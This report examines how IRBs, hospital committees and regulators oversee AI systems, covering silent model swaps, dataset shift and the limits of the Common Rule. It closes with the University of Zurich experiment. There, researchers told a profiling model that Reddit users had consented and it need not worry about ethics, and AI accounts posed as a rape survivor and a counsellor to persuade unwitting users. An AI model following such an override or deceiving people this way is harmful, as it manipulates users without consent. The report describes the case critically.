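# What existing review bodies miss when they are asked to oversee AI

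## How review bodies work and why AI is hard for them

A review body is a standing committee, unit or agency office that examines proposals or products and approves them, rejects them or gives advice. Large institutions run several. An institutional review board (IRB), which most countries outside the United States call a research ethics committee, reviews research on human participants. A hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics committee decides which medicines its doctors may use, and on what conditions. A bank's model risk unit tests and approves the quantitative models the bank relies on, and a company board's audit committee oversees the accounts and the controls behind them. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, do similar work from outside the institution.

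Review bodies are older than most of the AI systems they are now asked to oversee. Each was set up to review a particular kind of thing, such as a study protocol, a drug or a set of accounts. Its membership, forms and limited powers suit that purpose, and they stay the same when the institution gives it an AI system to review. Sometimes they work well enough, but when they don't, reviewers can follow their procedure correctly and still miss the risk that mattered.

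### Why institutions use the bodies they already have

Official advice in the US favours using existing bodies and processes to oversee AI. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group with industry members, jointly issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in 2025. It told hospitals that AI governance doesn't need a standalone team and that existing quality, safety and compliance structures should do the monitoring where possible. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Executive Office of the President, required major federal agencies to convene AI governance boards but let them use existing bodies. It also told them to reuse existing processes to avoid adding bureaucracy.

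An existing body also has authority that a new one would have to earn. Researchers already accept that an IRB can hold up a study, and doctors already work within the hospital's list of approved medicines. Some of the advantages are legal. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes hospital meetings to examine cases in which an AI tool contributed to a failure. Hospitals that hold these meetings inside a qualifying patient safety system may gain legal protection for the documents, which makes it easier for staff to speak frankly. A committee set up outside that system might not have this protection.

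Cost is another obstacle. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) points out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. To follow the Joint Commission's guidance in full, a hospital would need executives who understand AI, a multidisciplinary committee and continuous measurement of each tool's performance. Small hospitals tend to buy a finished product and trust the vendor. Among hospitals already using AI, 61% had checked a tool's accuracy on their own patients, and only 44% had checked it for bias. The paper also notes that hospitals rely on state licensing when they judge a doctor's competence, but no comparable agency vouches for AI. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in 2026, but it covers a hospital's governance and does not examine individual AI products, according to *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks;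 Joint Commission Launches Certification* (Healthcare Innovation).

These are good reasons for an institution to start with the review body it already has, but they have little to do with whether that body will catch problems with AI.

### Five questions about any review body

Five questions bring out most of what matters about how a body will handle a case:

1. What triggers review? The trigger is the rule that decides whether a case comes before the body at all. A committee that examines purchases above a set price will never see a free AI feature that arrives in a routine software upgrade.
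2. What file do the reviewers read? It may be a protocol, a test report or a vendor's brochure, and whatever the form has no box for tends to go unasked.
3. Who judges? This covers the members' expertise, the time they have and their independence from the people who want approval.
4. What can the body impose? Some bodies can refuse, attach conditions or order a halt. Others can only advise.
5. What happens after approval? Post-approval monitoring means checking how an approved study, product or model behaves once it is in use. Somebody has to do it, and somebody has to have the power to reopen the case.

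The documents a reviewer receives about an AI system may be harder to trust than the reviewer expects. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their AI models. Seven published quantitative safety results. Only one, Anthropic, named a fixed version that it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that customers receive the version described in the results. A committee could therefore read an honest safety report about a different system from the one it is buying.

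Having a seat on the committee does not guarantee that a reviewer can exercise judgment, either. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that reviewers need expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection within the organisation, and calls review without these "fictional human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervention requires an overseer who understands the system well enough to see that action is needed and has the control to take it. Giving people responsibility without that control creates an illusion of safety. Both papers draw on earlier research and offer no new measurements of committees, so they are more useful for identifying what to look for than for estimating how often oversight fails.

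### Blind spots, and when to call one inherited

A blind spot is a risk within a body's assigned task that its rules, membership or procedures make it unlikely to notice or act on. An audit committee that misses a drug interaction doesn't have a blind spot, because drug safety isn't part of its task. But when an institution asks an existing body to oversee AI, it enlarges that body's task, often without changing the rules, and blind spots arise where the rules don't cover the added work.

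Several other failures look similar from outside. An understaffed committee may have the right rules but too many files to review. Members with a conflict of interest may see the problem and approve anyway because they or their institution gain from approval. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a proposal for giving review bodies a veto over AI, lists the narrow scope of IRB review, thin funding and expertise, and capture by the institution as separate problems. Reasonable decisions can also turn out badly. If the reviewers knew of a risk, weighed it on the evidence they had and accepted it, the later harm does not show that they missed it.

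Missing expertise is a blind spot if the rules never call for a member who understands software, but it is understaffing if they do and the seat has been empty for a year. As a practical check, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting known errors in review files and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers keep missing a type of error even when they have plenty of time, the cause is probably a blind spot.

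Some blind spots are also inherited, meaning that they come from a feature the body had before it received AI to review. Three tests support the label:

- The feature existed before the body took on AI.
- The feature explains the miss. It is not enough that an old rule and a new failure turn up in the same place.
- A differently built reviewer would probably have caught the problem.

The last test is usually the hardest to meet because it requires showing that reviewers failed to notice something. The best evidence is that another reviewer or an outsider did notice it. If a committee created specifically for AI misses the same thing, inheritance becomes a weak explanation.

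The tests can also be applied to legislation, though it differs from a committee. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces gaps in AI law to assumptions carried over from product regulation, chiefly that a company develops a product before selling it and that its duties begin at the sale. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of 2025, defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a powerful system that a company uses only in-house. The case comfortably passes the first two tests, because the assumption is older than AI and directly explains the gap. It passes the third only on plausibility. Kwon and Casper offer nuclear regulation, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, as an example of a differently built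 reviewer. The comparison is fair, but their argument rests on legal texts, and they do not document a harmful system that escaped oversight because of the gap.

### How an approved system changes

Most reviews end in a decision on a particular day. There are at least five ways an AI system can come to differ from the reviewed version soon after that decision.

The most familiar kind of change is retraining, in which the developer trains the model on new data and releases a new version. The developer decides to do this, so in principle it can report the update. It is harder to know what the update will affect. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained narrow updates into language models, declared beforehand which questions each update should affect, and counted the answers that changed. With a common lightweight training method, only about 7 to 36% of the changed answers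 fell inside the declared area. One medical update raised accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 percentage points while changing 9.9% of the answers to them. A committee that looked only at the overall score would have seen a small improvement. This matters because regulators increasingly accept changes that a developer declares in advance. The experiments mainly used multiple-choice questions. Usama and Qadir also found a partial remedy. Training the new version to match the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary prompts cut the spillover three- to sevenfold for most updates of this kind.

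A model that learns continuously adjusts its parameters as it processes new cases in use. Nobody releases a new version, so there is no obvious time for a second review. Stored memory can have a similar effect without changing the parameters. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an AI agent that saves notes in one session and retrieves them in another may treat a passing error, or text planted by an attacker, as established knowledge.

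A vendor can also replace the underlying model. Many products are software built on a model that the vendor rents from another company, and the name on the contract may stay the same while the model behind it changes. Abraham and Bucknall traced one such name, "deepseek-chat" from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine companies in their sample document a way for customers to stay on a dated version, which helps until the company retires it. The study examined what companies disclose in public documents, so it cannot show how much behaviour changed with each release.

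Agentic AI carries out tasks in several steps with tools and limited human direction. New instructions or a new tool can also change what an agent does, even when the model stays the same. An assistant that could only draft payments poses a different risk once it can send them. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules apply mainly to the model, whereas many changes happen in the software around it. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), existing US guidance deals with models that change in distinct versions, and supervisors have no template for controlling changes in agents.

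Finally, a model can perform worse even though nobody has changed it or its software. One cause is dataset shift, a change in the people, data or practices a model encounters in use. A hospital might buy a new scanner or begin treating a different group of patients. Rules that require developers to report changes don't catch this, because the developer made none. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested a statistical alarm for such shifts on patient data from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, the alarm flagged every batch from the second hospital and raised no false alarms on the first, but it was much less reliable with small batches. It detects only changes in the incoming data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to patients' outcomes.

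An invented example shows how small changes add up. In January a hospital committee approves an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. The file describes a model with a page of instructions and no access to medical records, tested on messages from an adult clinic. In February the vendor switches to a newer model without renaming the product. In March the hospital's IT staff rewrite the instructions to make the replies shorter. In April the assistant gains tools to read medication lists and book appointments. In June the children's clinic starts using it. By July the model, instructions, tools and patients all differ from those in the file, but the approval still stands because nobody thought any single change was large enough to send back to the committee.

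Developers often decide for themselves whether a change is large enough. Kwon and Casper show that the California and New York laws on advanced AI let developers set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new disclosure, so a long run of small changes may never require one. Abraham and Bucknall propose firmer triggers: a measured jump in capability, a measured drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts, or any change to a listed component such as the instructions or tools. In the hospital example, these would catch the new instructions and tools, and also the new model if its behaviour had changed enough. They would miss the move to the children's clinic, because the system itself stayed the same.

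### Locked models and learning systems

Many approved AI systems do not keep learning in use, so continued learning cannot explain why they are hard to review, although people often say it does. These systems use locked models, whose parameters stay fixed after approval until someone deliberately releases a new version. Afdideh and colleagues note that medical devices with AI can learn in use, but that manufacturers generally lock them once a regulator has authorised them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports the same of most radiology tools that the FDA has cleared. Regulators elsewhere encourage locking. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that the Chinese and Japanese device regulators both tend to approve locked versions.

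A learning system changes its behaviour after approval through retraining, continuous learning or updates to its components. It can still run on a locked model, because "locked" describes the model rather than the whole system. The invented hospital assistant may have run on a locked model every day from January to July and still have been a learning system, because people kept changing its parts.

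Reviewers who wrongly believe that a tool is teaching itself will ask the vendor to freeze it. If the model is already locked, the vendor can agree without changing anything. Freezing a model does not correct dataset shift, and it may delay the retraining that would. A hospital worried about shift needs to measure the tool's performance on its own patients. One worried that the vendor will substitute a different model needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice before it changes. For an agent, the committee should reopen its review whenever the agent is given a new tool. The evidence that locking is common comes mostly from medical devices, where regulators insist on control over versions. Buyers of general-purpose language models have less assurance that the system will stay the same, though these systems also usually change because a company releases something new.

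## Institutional review boards and AI research

People who want oversight of AI in health research often turn to institutional review boards because the model is familiar, Friesen and colleagues observed in *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021). The boards have real power over the studies they review. But much AI research never reaches them, and US rules put some of its wider consequences outside their responsibility.

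### What IRBs were created for

Research ethics committees were created in response to medical abuse. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) traces them to the lethal experiments of the Second World War and the Nuremberg Code that followed. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016), the US government proposed reviewing studies before they start because researchers had mistreated participants. The paper puts the number of US boards at around 6,000. When the system began, a typical study had one lead researcher at one institution, and data were scarce and expensive to collect. Researchers usually dealt directly with the people who needed protection, and the obvious safeguards were to tell them the risks honestly and let them refuse.

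Many federal agencies share the main US regulations, known as the Common Rule. The rule dates from 1991, though much of its wording is older, and the current revision has applied to new studies since January 2019. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's online eCFR, requires each board to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are not, and someone with no other tie to the institution. It doesn't require any member to understand software or statistics. A board may invite outside experts, but they can't vote.

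An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and the institution's own officials cannot overrule a refusal. It can also suspend a study that departs from its requirements or has caused unexpected serious harm to participants. Its formal authority is therefore broad, but which AI projects come before it is a harder question.

### An AI study's route through US review

An invented example shows how the rules work. A university hospital wants a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that clinics can double-book those slots. Even an accurate model could do harm. If poorer patients miss more appointments because they depend on unreliable buses, the clinics will double-book them more often, and they will wait longer when they do arrive. The researchers plan to train the model on old records, try it in two clinics and then offer it to the whole hospital.

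An institutional review board first needs to know whether the Common Rule, the US federal policy for protecting human research subjects, applies. The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports (through a grant, for example) or otherwise regulates. Research that a company funds itself may therefore fall outside it, although the FDA has comparable rules for the research it regulates.

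Next, the project must count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A plan to publish a method that other hospitals can use would normally qualify, but a plan to shorten this hospital's own queues might not. The definition excludes certain activities, including some public health surveillance, criminal investigations and national security operations.

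The study must also involve a human subject, meaning a living person about whom the researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows the person's identity or can readily work it out. The hospital team meets no patients during training. If a separate data office removes the names and record numbers and keeps the key to itself, the training work will probably involve no human subjects, and the board will have nothing to review.

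Even if the researchers handle identifiable records, the work may be exempt. One exemption applies when they record the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, and don't contact the patients or try to re-identify them. Another applies when HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, already governs the use of identifiable health information for research or hospital operations. These exemptions make sense if privacy is the main danger, but they don't depend on whether the finished model will treat poorer patients fairly.

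Other exemptions could cover other AI studies. Research on normal teaching methods in schools is often exempt, and so are federal projects that test changes to public benefit programs, which could include a trial of AI in a benefits office. Brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree to take part, such as playing an online game, can also be exempt. This last exemption does not cover studies that deceive participants unless they agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. The Reddit users in the University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment, discussed in the next section, had not agreed to this.

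Unlike the training work, the trial in the two clinics will change how real patients are treated, and the board has to judge its level of risk. Risk is "minimal" if it is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. For listed kinds of minimal-risk research, the chair or one experienced member can review the study alone, though only the full board can refuse it. Boards can also waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable without the waiver, as Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials. A trial of appointment scheduling might well get both a single reviewer and a waiver.

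The trial's reviewers must find that the researchers have minimized the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that the selection of participants is equitable. They can ask whether poorer patients in the two clinics will wait longer, because that is a risk to participants and so part of the board's task.

Review boards supervise studies less closely after approving them. Studies approved by the full board normally need another review at least once a year, but those approved by a single member usually don't, and neither do studies with only data analysis left. Researchers must report any change they propose and wait for approval before making it, except to remove an immediate hazard. This works for changes the researchers plan themselves, but less well if a vendor replaces the model behind a product name without telling them.

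Once the hospital adopts the scheduling model for routine use, the research is over and the board's authority ends. In this example, the board would have reviewed a trial in two clinics, but not the model's training or its use across the hospital.

### De-identified data

Early AI studies often use de-identified records, as in the training stage above. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) calls retrospective access to such records the most common ethical pathway for AI studies at the first stage, but gives no count. The United States allows this, and *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2023) lists the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands among the countries where researchers can use such data with limited ethical review or none. The reasoning is that ethics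 review exists largely to protect the people whose data researchers use, and that removing their identities removes most of the danger to them.

One objection is that researchers can combine datasets in ways that reveal a person's identity, and language models may make this easier. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a toolkit for IRBs from a clinical trials policy center, therefore suggests that boards also consider whether data are "linkable" to a person, regardless of their legal label. The Common Rule already requires federal agencies to reconsider the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list technologies that can make data identifiable.

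The other objection concerns people harmed by the finished model, whom better anonymization would not protect. McKay and colleagues cite a US healthcare algorithm that affected millions of people. It used patients' past costs to estimate their medical needs. Less money had historically been spent on African American patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk than white patients. Removing names from the data would not have fixed this, because the error came partly from the developers' choice of what to predict. McKay and colleagues use the case to illustrate bias, and they don't suggest that an ethics committee had exempted the algorithm from review. The case shows the kind of harm that a privacy-based trigger for review misses, but not how often research approved or exempted under that trigger causes it.

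The trigger for IRB review is the strongest candidate for an inherited blind spot in how boards oversee AI, because it is decades old and directly explains why they don't see these projects. Data access committees could plausibly review them. Many medical databases have such a committee, which decides who may use the data and so receives requests for de-identified records by default. McKay and colleagues propose that these committees take on ethical review, but concede that they too can misjudge harm to groups, and that some consist of only one or two people from the research team that holds the data.

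### Projects classed as practice

A project can also fall outside research review because the institution regards it as ordinary work. The MRCT Center's toolkit reflects the usual US position that improving a local process is generally not research, but may become research if the aim is to apply the lessons more widely. Some such line is necessary because hospitals change their forms, rotas and software all the time, and an IRB could not review every change. But the same AI system can fall on either side of the line, depending on how its sponsors describe their purpose.

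*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital's AI assistant, which answers staff questions using patients' records, hospital documents and medical literature. The ethics committee classified the project as a "practice study", which allowed live use without a formal clinical trial protocol. In the first month, 28 senior doctors held 482 conversations. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it in 14,910 conversations between May 8 and October 13, 2025.

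The hospital designed the tool to be optional and "non-interventional", meaning that it would not alter clinical responsibilities or decision-making. Yet a quarter of the pilot conversations began with a request for help with a diagnosis. In one, the tool suggested tuberculosis, which the doctors had not considered and then tried to rule out. Another user complained that it seemed to confuse preventive and therapeutic uses of blood thinners, which require different doses. A tool that prompts a doctor to investigate another disease has some influence on care, even if the doctor makes the decision.

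It is hard to tell from the study how good that influence was. Griot and colleagues set out to measure adoption and deliberately collected no patient outcomes. In the pilot, users rated only 47 of 815 eligible responses, 25 positively and 22 negatively, and they gave less feedback once the assistant was in routine use.

The project still had oversight after the committee's decision. The hospital's medical leadership authorized it, the data protection officer was consulted, and doctors from several specialties tried the system before launch. The hospital also notified the Belgian medicines agency of the system as an in-house medical device. But the label meant there was no trial protocol, and so no occasion to define in advance what would count as harm to patients and who would look for it.

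The committee decided under Belgian arrangements, so its decision is not direct evidence of how a US board would have ruled. The deployment might even have counted as research under the Common Rule's definition, since Griot and colleagues present it as a replicable model for other hospitals, which sounds a good deal like generalizable knowledge. There is also no evidence that the assistant hurt anyone or that a trial protocol would have improved it. The case shows that a committee can classify the clinical use of a language model as something other than a trial without breaking any rule that Griot and colleagues mention.

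Sometimes the people running a project decide for themselves, in public, whether it needs informed consent. In *Looking before we leap*, Kherroubi Garcia (2023) describes a nonprofit that had mental health supporters use ChatGPT to write replies more quickly. Its founder claimed that the experiment was exempt from requiring users' informed consent, and a long argument followed on social media.

### The clause on long-range effects

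When the appointment study does reach a board, a member might want to ask what would happen if every hospital in the country adopted the model. But under the Common Rule, at 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within their responsibility. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy.

*Tracing Changes in Regulatory Language*, from the National Academies Press, sets out how the wording changed. The review criteria of 1974 contained no such limit. A 1979 proposal would have excluded all possible effects of applying the knowledge. In the final rule of 1981, officials narrowed the exclusion by adding the word "long-range" and the example about public policy, and the clause has stayed essentially the same since. This change suggests that boards may still consider effects that follow soon after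 a study. If the hospital intends to switch on its scheduling model everywhere the month after the trial, longer waits for poorer patients are hardly a long-range effect. But the rule gives no cut-off, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that different boards may read the exclusion differently.

There are good reasons to keep IRBs from weighing the distant consequences of research. Members of a hospital's IRB have no special skill in predicting public policy. If they could consider such consequences, they could block a sound study of a welfare program because they disliked what politicians might do with the results. Someone also has to decide where the board's job ends. Bioethics Today's *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* treats bias as an important issue in medical AI but acknowledges the objection that applications of research fall outside an IRB's authority.

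The clause is a bigger problem for AI research because a study may produce the tool that people will use. A laboratory finding about a disease usually needs years of further work before it affects a patient, and other reviewers examine it during that time. But a hospital can start using a trained model almost immediately. Rahimzadeh and colleagues worry that the clause may limit protection against algorithmic injustice, particularly harm to communities and social groups.

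The clause is also lopsided, and this is the hardest criticism to answer. Under the same paragraph, boards weigh risks to participants against the importance of the knowledge a study may produce. A board can therefore credit the scheduling study with the good its findings might do at other hospitals while leaving out the long-range harm they might do there.

Even so, the clause looks like a sensible limit on a committee whose job is to protect participants. It puts long-range effects outside the board's task, so a board that leaves them out is not failing at its job. The problem arises when a university or hospital treats IRB approval as clearance for a model's wider use and assigns nobody else to consider that use. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite some authors who draw a similar conclusion, that IRBs may not be the best bodies to oversee these trials. Repealing the clause would also not affect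 projects on de-identified data, since they leave the process before any board applies its criteria.

### How well committees review what they see

Boards had trouble weighing risks before AI arrived. Lidz and colleagues studied 104 protocol reviews by 20 panels at ten large US medical institutions (summarized in Bloss and colleagues). The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. Half the reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits, although the Common Rule requires one for approval. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. When protocols excluded groups of people without an explicit justification, the panels did not discuss the exclusion in 60% of cases.

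Members of a review board may have settled a point before the meeting, so silence in a review doesn't prove that nobody considered it. The pattern still matters for AI, because panels that let an unexplained exclusion pass in an ordinary trial can easily miss a training dataset that leaves out the same people. They also put most of their effort into consent forms, which studies of old records often don't have. If a board today approves an AI study without comparing its risks and benefits, the reason may have little to do with the technology.

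The most direct recent evidence on committees and AI comes from Tanzania. Haule and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 10 research ethics committees between October 2023 and June 2024, and published the results in June 2026. Fifteen were committee members and ten headed the secretariats that handle the paperwork. One secretariat head said staff could check that forms were complete but lacked the capacity to evaluate algorithmic fairness or bias. Others said their written procedures did not cover AI, their training dealt with conventional trials, and they had no systems for checking datasets or following an algorithm's outputs. Another called monitoring after approval "nearly impossible" with the staff and money available.

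Much of the difficulty has little to do with AI. Some protocols waited two or three months for review because committees could not pay for meetings, a problem that would also affect vaccine trials. Fewer than ten of the country's 17 registered committees consistently work at full capacity. Interviewees said AI research also required outside technical reviewers, who were hard to schedule, and raised questions that the existing forms and checklists did not cover. Only one of the 15 committee members interviewed was an information technologist, while five were doctors and three were lawyers.

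Haule and colleagues interviewed people about what they found difficult, but did not examine review files or test whether committees missed bias in particular protocols. The remark about completed forms came from an administrator, whose job does not normally include judging a study's ethics. Interviewees were chosen for their involvement in review, with some added because they were available, so the results don't show how common these difficulties are in Tanzania, let alone in the United States. The paper also treats AI systems as continually evolving and overstates how much this contributes to the difficulty, since a committee without technical help would also struggle to review a model that doesn't change.

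Two British projects were less critical of the committee model than the Tanzanian complaints might suggest. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and its partners reviewed the literature, held workshops and interviewed experts from universities and industry. Kherroubi Garcia, a co-author of their report, lists six problems they identified. Committees lack expertise and resources, for example, and traditional research ethics assumes a closer relationship between researcher and subject than AI research usually involves. Company committees often have more money than university ones but disclose less about how they decide. The report nonetheless recommends adapting the committees by having them ask researchers for statements on wider social effects and recruit members with more varied expertise, including people whom the research affects.

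*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop that the University of Oxford held on the same subject in March 2024. Participants generally agreed that existing ethics review was a good basis for overseeing AI research, but they were less sure that it was fast enough. The best technique for a study might change between approval and the start of work, so they suggested periodic reviews and a panel of AI specialists whom committees could consult. Some also feared that committees would be too strict with AI because it was new. In their view, the presence of an AI tool should not by itself decide how much scrutiny a project gets.

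That warning deserves some weight, because a committee that sends every study using automated transcription to a full meeting will have less time for studies in which a model influences treatment. But the participants were Oxford researchers and representatives of Oxford's own committees, and everyone who wrote the paper took part. They were better placed to describe delays and confusing forms than to notice what the whole system overlooks. Kerasidou and colleagues themselves cite a concern from the Ada Lovelace report that committees without AI guidance fall back on data protection law, which can reduce a broad ethical question to one about data handling.

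Lack of expertise is a recurring complaint in all of these places, and the design of the rules is partly to blame. A US board can meet the Common Rule's specific membership requirements without any member who could question a model's error rates. But the rule also requires boards to have enough expertise for the research they commonly review, and it lets them consult outside experts. A board that reviews AI studies every month and never consults a specialist is using its existing powers badly.

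### Repairs

Most proposed fixes improve the documents that reviewers read. The MRCT Center's toolkit, developed with the review company WCG, begins with a decision tree that follows the legal steps from whether a project is research to its level of risk. The toolkit then divides AI projects into three stages. In discovery, or early development, the main concerns are the source of the data and consent for their use. In translation, researchers test how well the system performs. In deployment, which calls for the closest scrutiny, they use a validated system in a study where it could affect participants' care.

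Reviewers using the toolkit should find out whether the training data represent the people the system will serve, who checks its outputs before anyone acts on them, and whether participants understand that their data cannot be removed from a trained model. For monitoring after approval, reviewers establish whether the model is locked or adaptive, then agree with the researchers in advance on what change in performance or risk will bring the study back to the board. This improves on waiting for researchers to propose an amendment because it can also catch dataset shift.

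However, the MRCT Center's toolkit doesn't expand the range of projects that need IRB review. If a project is not research, or involves no human subjects, the decision tree advises that IRB review is generally not required. The toolkit would help a board ask better questions about the two-clinic scheduling trial, but the training work and the hospital-wide launch would still go unreviewed. The MRCT Center also acknowledges that boards may not get complete information about proprietary systems, and it reports no results from boards that have used the toolkit.

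Universities are also making similar tools. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduced a questionnaire on which researchers explain risks such as bias and hallucination and describe how they will tell participants about the AI. Researchers must submit it even with applications for exempt studies, so the office sees some projects that would otherwise receive little attention. The form was a pilot, and the university stressed that it did not change what reviewers expect. The PRIM&R *Big Data IRB Collaborative*, a partnership between a professional association for research ethics and a group of institutions, is drafting checklists and a worksheet for deciding whether the reuse of data involves human subjects. The worksheet should make these decisions more consistent, but it can't extend review to projects that fall outside the definition of human subjects research.

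Staged review goes further by changing when a committee reviews a project as well as what it reads. The Ada Lovelace report recommends reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for instance when researchers collect the data and again when they publish. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose matching the level of oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. A committee would then not need to demand evidence of clinical safety for an early prototype, and would have a reason to review the prototype again when it reaches patients. Each extra stage takes time, though, and the Tanzanian committees were already struggling to complete one stage.

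Only a few proposals cover research that the Common Rule leaves out. One, from McKay and colleagues, is to use data access committees. Another is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that considers the downstream effects of research and makes ethical reflection a condition of funding. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which investigators would describe the possible risks to society, identify the groups most likely to bear them and commit to ways of reducing them.

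Tying review to funding avoids both of the IRB's obstacles. A grant program can require a review whether or not the data identify anyone, and the federal clause on long-range effects doesn't bind a separate panel. In the scheduling example, the researchers would have to think about double-booked patients before they trained the model, when they could still choose to predict something else, such as which patients need help with transport. However, the panel doesn't review projects that receive no money from a participating program. McKay and colleagues call the Stanford board a promising alternative but expect such panels to take time to establish at scale, whereas data access committees already exist.

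Changing the federal rules would reach more institutions, but the federal offices that might prepare such changes have shrunk. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US health department, approved two sets of advice on AI in 2022, *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* in July and *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* in October. The MRCT Center's toolkit lists the October document among existing federal guidelines, but SACHRP's 2022 recommendations page describes such documents as advisory, not official department policy, so no board had to follow them.

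HHS ended SACHRP, its advisory committee on human research protections, on March 31, 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs, fell to about 10 staff that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Its director, Molly Klote, had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study provisions of the revised Common Rule. Defino's *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (2025) reports that she lost her job in July 2025 after six months. In June 2026, the definition of a human subject, the exemptions for de-identified records and the clause on long-range effects were still in force.

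## The University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They wanted to measure how persuasive large language models are when readers don't know an AI is writing. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Unlike many AI projects, this one went to an ethics committee, months before it began. The university says that the committee objected to the two things that later caused the scandal, and that the researchers went ahead anyway.

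### The review in April 2024

The committee belongs to the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. In April 2024 it reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The project had four studies. In The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), a university spokeswoman said one of them would use chatbots in online forums, including Reddit's.

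The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This account comes from the university's press office, which gave it a year later, during a scandal. It leaves unclear how firmly the committee expressed its concerns, and whether the researchers mentioned in their application that the accounts would pretend to be particular kinds of people.

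Following the advice literally would have ended the experiment. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators wrote in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission if asked. Telling users about the AI would also have deprived the researchers of the unsuspecting audience they wanted.

### The experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. For each post, the system generated 16 replies,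 a model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted that reply after a delay of at least ten minutes.

No user had agreed to take part in the experiment, but the researchers told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent and that it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media published these instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

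The researchers started with 34 accounts. Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks, and the other 13 kept posting. By the moderators' count, the bots posted about 1,700 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented one account that described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, another that argued "as a Black man" against Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The draft explains the profiling in detail but never mentions these false identities.

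In their defence, the researchers said that one of them had read every comment to keep out harmful content. If so, a researcher read the rape victim's story and left it up. The political scientist Kevin Munger pointed out that their registered plan allowed this check to happen "before or shortly after" a comment appeared (Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*).

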